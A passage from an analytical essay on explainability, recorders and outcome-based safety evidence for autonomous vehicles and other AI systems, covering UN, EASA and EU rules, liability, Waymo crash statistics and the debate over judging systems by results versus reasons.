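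A rule that favours stopping at the roadside is easy to test. It would have helped the drivers stuck behind stationary robotaxis, but that same preference went wrong in the Cruise collision. An exception for severe failures might not have covered the Cruise car, because Exponent found no failed hardware or software in it. The standard also requires the manoeuvre to minimise safety risks, and that general duty would have had to override the preference for the roadside.

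China deals with recorders in a separate standard, GB 44497-2024, which took effect for new types of vehicle in January 2026.

### Explanations in the cockpit and after the flight

Aviation guidance addresses explanation much more directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right level of detail and the right time, about how an AI application produces its results.

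EASA then separates two audiences. "Operational" explainability is for the people who use the system as it runs, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. "Development and post-operational" explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, who have more time and need more detail. The difference affects almost every design decision:

| | For users in operation | For developers and investigators |
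|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deciding whether to accept the system's output | Checking the design, or finding out what went wrong |
| Detail | Matched to the task, the situation and the user's expertise | Deep enough to examine the learned model and its data |
| Timing | Soon enough to act on, with more on request | During development, or after the flight |
| On the rover | A message within 5 seconds of a stop | The log, the original pictures and the detector itself |

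Applicants also have to consider whether the explanation is valid, so a pleasant but false message would fail. EASA wants the system to record the data people will need after the flight to explain its behaviour and its interactions with users, and it wants a way to retrieve that data. The recordings are used for routine safety monitoring and accident investigation. The concept paper treats the record as part of explainability, while the UN road rules require a record but leave its use to others.

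The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves the most autonomous category for later. It is guidance rather than law. In November 2025, EASA began to turn it into formal provisions with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that also covers assistance and teaming. Neither document would cover a drone that flies itself without supervision, although investigators would find that kind of machine's behaviour the hardest to reconstruct.

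### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies across industries and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that shortlist job applicants. Several of its articles bear on explanation:

| Article | What it requires | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | Providers, the organisations using the system, and authorities |
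| 13 | The system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, with instructions that cover its limits and how to read the logs | The organisation using it |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Investigators |
| 73 | Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days after a death | Market authorities |
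| 86 | The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI's role in it and the main elements of the decision | The person affected |

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident, but the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Without this rule, a company could destroy the best evidence of why the rover's detector failed by retraining it the morning after an accident.

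For most systems, Article 12 specifies the purposes of the log, such as identifying risky situations, but not its fields or sampling rate. A log that stored only one entry a minute could therefore arguably comply.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that ERTICO lists as in force, has changed the timetable. During the negotiations, the EU's Council and Parliament both backed 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026.

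The Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws. When the Commission writes future rules on AI safety components under those laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Articles 12 and 13. Those requirements do not include the incident-reporting duty or the right to an explanation. The EU already has approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March 2026. The Act will have to influence cars through such rules.

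Oddly, the Act will give a right to an explanation to a job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system, but not to a cyclist knocked down by a driverless car. The rover is neither a car nor an aircraft, so its status would depend mostly on EU machinery law and on whether its learned detector counts as a safety component. The detector might not count as one because the rover also has an independent monitor that contains no learned model.

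### Evidence for an injured person

The cyclist may do better under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. It covers products that manufacturers place on the market after 9 December 2026. Its rules on evidence partly solve the problem Buiten and colleagues describe, in which a claimant has to prove a defect with information the producer holds.

Suppose a rover runs over a worker's foot, and the worker sues the supplier. The case could proceed as follows:

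1. The worker presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the injury and a witness's account.
2. The court can then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This could include the event log and the record of software updates.
3. The court can require the supplier to present that evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which matters if the log consists of lines such as "SM2 0.84 < 1.00 BRK 1".
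4. If the supplier fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the rover was defective.
5. The supplier can try to rebut the presumption.

The court must also presume a defect if the worker shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If the worker still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, for instance because the product is technically complex, the court must presume it once the worker shows that it is likely.

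These rules make an unexplainable machine harder to defend, though they do not require anyone to build an explainable one. A supplier can use a complete log to show that the worker stepped in front of the rover too late for any brake to work, and may have little other evidence to rebut a presumption.

A supplier can disclose only the evidence it has, so it might hope to gain by recording nothing. The presumption for complex products reduces that advantage, and a mandatory recorder would remove it. The directive also excludes damage from nuclear accidents where international conventions already cover the liability, so it might protect the worker with the injured foot but not someone exposed to radiation from a drum the rover had broken.

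### Who is entitled to what

Arranged by recipient, the rules look uneven:

| Person | What they can expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approval authority | A safety case, and probably an explanation of collisions in testing | UN rules and guidance |
| Accident investigator | Recorded events, time series and images | UN rules; similar data under EASA's guidance |
| Pilot or air traffic controller | An explanation in time to use it | EASA's guidance |
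| Rejected job applicant | An explanation of the AI's role in the decision | AI Act, once Article 86 applies |
| Injured person | Evidence, through a court | Product Liability Directive |
| Passenger whose car brakes hard for no visible reason | No clear right to an explanation | None of these |

Few passengers need a legal right to know why a car braked, so the lack of one may be acceptable. Requiring injured people to start a lawsuit before they can see the record is harder to defend.

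### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Manufacturers object most often to the burden. Regulators wanted the next version of the ordinary crash recorder to take 10 samples a second, up from 2. A car at 30 m/s travels 15 m between samples at the lower rate and 3 m at the higher, a large difference for anyone reconstructing a crash. The recorder group chose the higher rate in March 2026 despite the industry's opposition, but in June GlobalAutoRegs still recorded disagreement between governments and industry over sampling rates.

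Testing, wear on memory chips and false triggers are likely to be more serious problems than storage space, since ten numbers a second take up almost none. Two industry groups argued that, for lorries, a sudden-deceleration trigger is too sensitive to justify storing time series over several months. Regulators have accommodated some of these concerns. One proposal would let lorries and buses that stop often keep certain data in temporary memory unless something else happens, which would reduce wear.

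Japan has made a more principled objection. It argues that a regulator should identify a problem with the existing rules before adding to them, and should not require more data just because it is available. The test is sensible, and several data fields would pass it easily. The Cruise and Waymo cases already show why a recorder should store a car's movements after a collision and the reason for each long stop.

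In the United States, NHTSA has cut back its incident reporting for automated driving, and describes the new version as less burdensome and more focused on safety-critical information. Consumer Reports (2026) listed data and reporting among the main subjects of its comments on the UN draft, and said credible oversight needs them. The two positions conflict only if the questions NHTSA removed were useful.

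Recording images raises stronger privacy objections than recording numbers. Fourteen seconds of video can show a bystander's face and the front door of a clinic. The UN design limits this problem by recording only a short window around a trigger, which seems a fair compromise for public roads. This works less well for near misses, because a second-phase recorder with a sensitive trigger would film far more people who had nothing to do with an accident.

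Trade secrets seldom justify withholding data from an investigator, though they may justify withholding it from competitors. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to take confidential information into account and lets them limit who sees it. Waymo first called its figures on stopped cars confidential and then disclosed them, which apparently gave its competitors little help.

### Are the rules too vague?

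The UN rules require manufacturers to explain how they interpret "competent and careful human driver", but set no single number for how safe a car must be. The draft guidance contains no presumption that any one method is better than another. Companies could therefore present very different arguments for similar cars, and authorities could disagree about the same argument.

Parts of the guidance have moved away from numbers. One proposed note concerns whether a manufacturer has done "sufficient" tests of the fallback. The revised version no longer refers to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, of the kind used to calculate the rover's 299 trials, and instead encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios. Another proposed note, on tests with people, does encourage manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants, and warns them not to test only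 engineers.

Defenders reply that fixed tests designed for current systems would miss future faults. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones, and *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the adopted text as technology-neutral. A published list of scenarios would also tempt manufacturers to build cars that can handle little beyond those scenarios. In October 2026, authorities and industry held the first of a series of workshops on applying the rules. GlobalAutoRegs says the workshops should produce shared interpretations and proposals for amendments.

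That reply is convincing for the level of safety, which depends on the vehicle and the roads, but not for the recorder. A manufacturer may need freedom to choose how it argues that a car is safe, but it doesn't need the same freedom over whether to log when each component received a message.

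## Is explainability needed if a system can be shown to be safe without it?

A manufacturer that can choose how to argue that its car is safe might want to offer only crash statistics. If the car injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, it isn't obvious why anyone also needs to know how it makes decisions. Doctors have faced a similar question about their treatments for much longer.

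### The case for judging by results

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for about 70 years without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it does. They trust both drugs because of their results in patients.

Convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the people who took neither, and the researchers stopped the trial early. When causes are this poorly understood, carefully testing results protects patients better than a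 good theory does. A hospital that chose a less accurate diagnostic program because it was easier to explain would miss more disease.

*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. People also tend to want it as a means to something else, such as preventing discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. An employer can check for discrimination by comparing how a program treats different groups of applicants, without understanding how the program works.

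Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A judge can give reasons for a decision, but those reasons may be a rationalisation, and appeal courts seldom overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was believable. A committee of the British House of Lords wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and law, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". Zerilli and colleagues object that this could keep the best systems out of the fields with most to gain from them. They think the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

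They still support a right to an explanation, as long as it resembles the reasons people give each other. For example, an insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the lowest price if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. But they oppose treating a network's inner workings as the ideal explanation.

Robotaxis are an example of the harm that waiting for explanations can cause. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until someone could explain every decision, and people had driven those miles instead, there would have been about 55 more of these crashes. Anyone who wants to make explainability a condition of deployment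 has to address this difference.

### Where the 275 million miles come from

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far a fleet must drive to prove its safety by results alone. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The reasoning is the same as for the rover's 299 trials, with a much lower failure rate. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, then to claim with confidence C that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, it must drive

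n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. With R = 0.9999999891 and C = 0.95, n is about 275 million.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if the fleet has no deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 578 million. Even a fleet that was 80% safer than human drivers would have about a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

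"No worse than human drivers" is also a modest claim. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that it is better. For the same improvement in reported injuries, which are much more common than deaths, it would need only 161 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised estimates in the billions for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure doesn't rely on that approximation.

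Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could prove a car's safety by test driving before selling it, because 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Koopman called the work dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither its questions nor its answers were dated, and that aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions almost 25 years earlier.

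The arithmetic still holds, but the fleets are now much larger. Waymo had driven more than 271 million miles by the end of June and had been adding roughly 50 million a quarter, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. It did so while carrying paying passengers, so the evidence was available only after the cars were in service.

### What the robotaxi record supports

Waymo's mileage doesn't settle the question about deaths. The company's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries and covers only surface streets, while the figure of 1.09 covers all American roads.

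For serious injuries, the evidence is strong. Even if Waymo has been lucky, the upper 95% limit for a count of 3 is about 7.8, which is less than a seventh of the 58 expected from human drivers. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent. The advantage varied by type of crash, from 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions to 48% fewer where one vehicle ran into the back of another. (The figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.)

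Waymo chose the methods behind these numbers, so outside checks matter. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet look less safe than its crash rate would suggest. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

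### A new city and a new version

The total conceals how little is known about the newer cities. Waymo publishes crash rates for each one, from which it is possible to work out how surprising its record would be if its cars were only as safe as human drivers:

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of doing this well if no safer than human drivers |
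|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.1% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 32 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | Under 0.1% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo lists Atlanta as a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one in seven chance of also having no serious crashes. 8.6 million miles provide almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.1 deaths over that distance.

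Although the same software drives in both cities, the Phoenix miles are evidence of safety in Atlanta only if crashes in the two cities have similar causes, which no mileage total can establish. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* similarly argues that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can undermine a model's use in new settings. Austin may already be an example of a city where the results differ. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents it as an exception to the independent study's good result, although Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Whether Waymo appears safer in a given city may depend on which crashes people count.

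A software update raises the same problem everywhere at once, because the 275 million miles are, strictly, evidence only about the versions that drove them. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would have to leave a new version unchanged for more than 16 months to repeat the test for deaths. The test for serious injuries would take under a month, since about 14 million miles without one would show that the new version was no worse than human drivers.

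But passengers would also want to know that the new version was no worse than the old one. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, the fleet would have one about every two and a half months on average, instead of every five. It would still look far safer than human drivers, and the increase could take years to detect from crash counts. Engineers who know what the update changed, and which failures that change could cause, can look for those failures straight away.

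The comparison with medicines is also weakest here. An aspirin tablet is the same chemical it was last year, so old trials still apply to it. Similarly, Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human thinking is opaque in much the same way from one person to the next and changes slowly. AI systems differ from one another and change quickly. Hill accepts that if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and people had watched it behave predictably for a long time, there might be no relevant difference between it and people.

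### Why people also want reasons

An average can hide a dangerous failure that occurs in only a few places. Suppose a car has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles almost everywhere, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, but is 100 times worse than they are in the 0.1% of miles that pass through one kind of roadworks. Its overall rate is then

0.999 × 0.67 + 0.001 × 377 ≈ 1.05

which is still 72% lower than the human rate. The roadworks figures are invented, but the situation isn't far-fetched. In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its safety comparison could not have revealed the problem because it leaves out freeways. Regulators could act without knowing the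 cause, but engineers need at least some idea of it to choose a repair and to judge whether the same fault could appear on city streets.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, to argue that repair needs a deeper explanation than the kind Zerilli and colleagues prefer. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's automatic stability system, which pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. The everyday explanation that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it is accurate, but it omits the most important fact for an engineer, that the design relied so heavily on a single sensor. The rover's monitor has the same weakness in the history where its own sensor fails.

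The example is convincing about repair but less so about opaque models, because the fault lay in a design that engineers could read. With a neural network, they might collect more pictures of roadworks, retrain it and test it again without ever learning why it had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue, independently of the crash, that designers bear more responsibility for what a machine does because they can inspect and change it far more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain. They conclude that machines should face the stricter standard by default, but accept that an exception might be justified if the standard kept out a powerful system that could bring a breakthrough.

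Blame and appeal depend more directly on reasons. A rejected job applicant who hears that the program is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether this decision was among the other 5%. Likewise, an injured cyclist's lawyer cannot determine from a low crash rate whether the car, the cyclist or another driver caused the collision. Zerilli and colleagues agree that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis.

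### Positions in between

One compromise is to treat explanations as one kind of evidence in a safety case. Waymo already treats its crash figures similarly, describing them as a retrospective check and saying that it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. Crash figures can't show whether a new version is ready, because it hasn't driven yet. Farrell and colleagues describe a prototype that suggests diagnoses and tests for emergency patients. Its developers built it from rules that clinicians had specified, so that staff could examine its reasoning before relying on it. But the history of mastectomy shows that a persuasive theory can be false, and a safety case can contain such a theory too. An explanation should therefore count as evidence only if it makes predictions that have been tested.

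A pneumonia model shows why it can help to understand a model's predictions as well as test them. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. This was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but using the model to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. Those who favour judging by results give good advice when they say hospitals should use a model only for the exact task on which it has been tested, but somebody first had to notice how this model treated asthma and work out why.

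Another compromise is to require good records and leave real-time explanations optional. This mostly avoids the objection that explainability reduces accuracy, since a car can keep a log without driving worse. Records are often enough for repairing faults and assigning blame, because investigators have weeks to study them. But they are not enough for an operator who must decide within seconds whether to restart a rover, and they can't show why a learned detector mistook a shadow for a drum.

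Systems that could cause more harm could also be required to provide more explanation. Zerilli and colleagues would combine certification with regular performance checks for medical screening and parole, and might accept certification alone for a program that recommends films. But accuracy also matters most when the potential harm is greatest, so the size of that harm can't determine whether accuracy or explainability should take priority when they conflict.

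The case for judging a system by its results is strongest for common machines that seldom change, and weakest for rare machines and new versions, which produce little outcome data. A large robotaxi fleet can gather convincing figures on injuries within months. The rover, driving without a break at 0.5 m/s, would cover about 9,800 miles a year and take 28,000 years to reach 275 million miles. Miles are a poor measure of risk in a waste store, but any other measure would have the same shortage of data. The rover's owner therefore has to rely on knowing how it works, backed by injected faults and other tests.

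### Where the sides really differ

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that people could investigate, such as whether minor crashes have the same causes as fatal ones. If they do, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes are substantial evidence about its risk of deaths. But if deaths come mostly from rare, unrelated faults, the injury record could look excellent until a disaster occurred.

The two sides also make different assumptions about how often an update introduces a dangerous fault that ordinary testing misses. Companies could help settle this by publishing crash rates and newly discovered faults for each software version, which would show how well one version's record predicts the next version's.

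Requiring explainability sacrifices little accuracy if Rudin is right that readable models often perform just as well, but a lot if she is wrong. The benefit is uncertain too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate, and trials can test this for each use.

No safety trial could settle whether people are owed an explanation for its own sake. Someone who thinks an injured cyclist is entitled to know what happened will want one even if it prevents no future crash, while someone who cares only about the number of injuries will want one only where it reduces that number.
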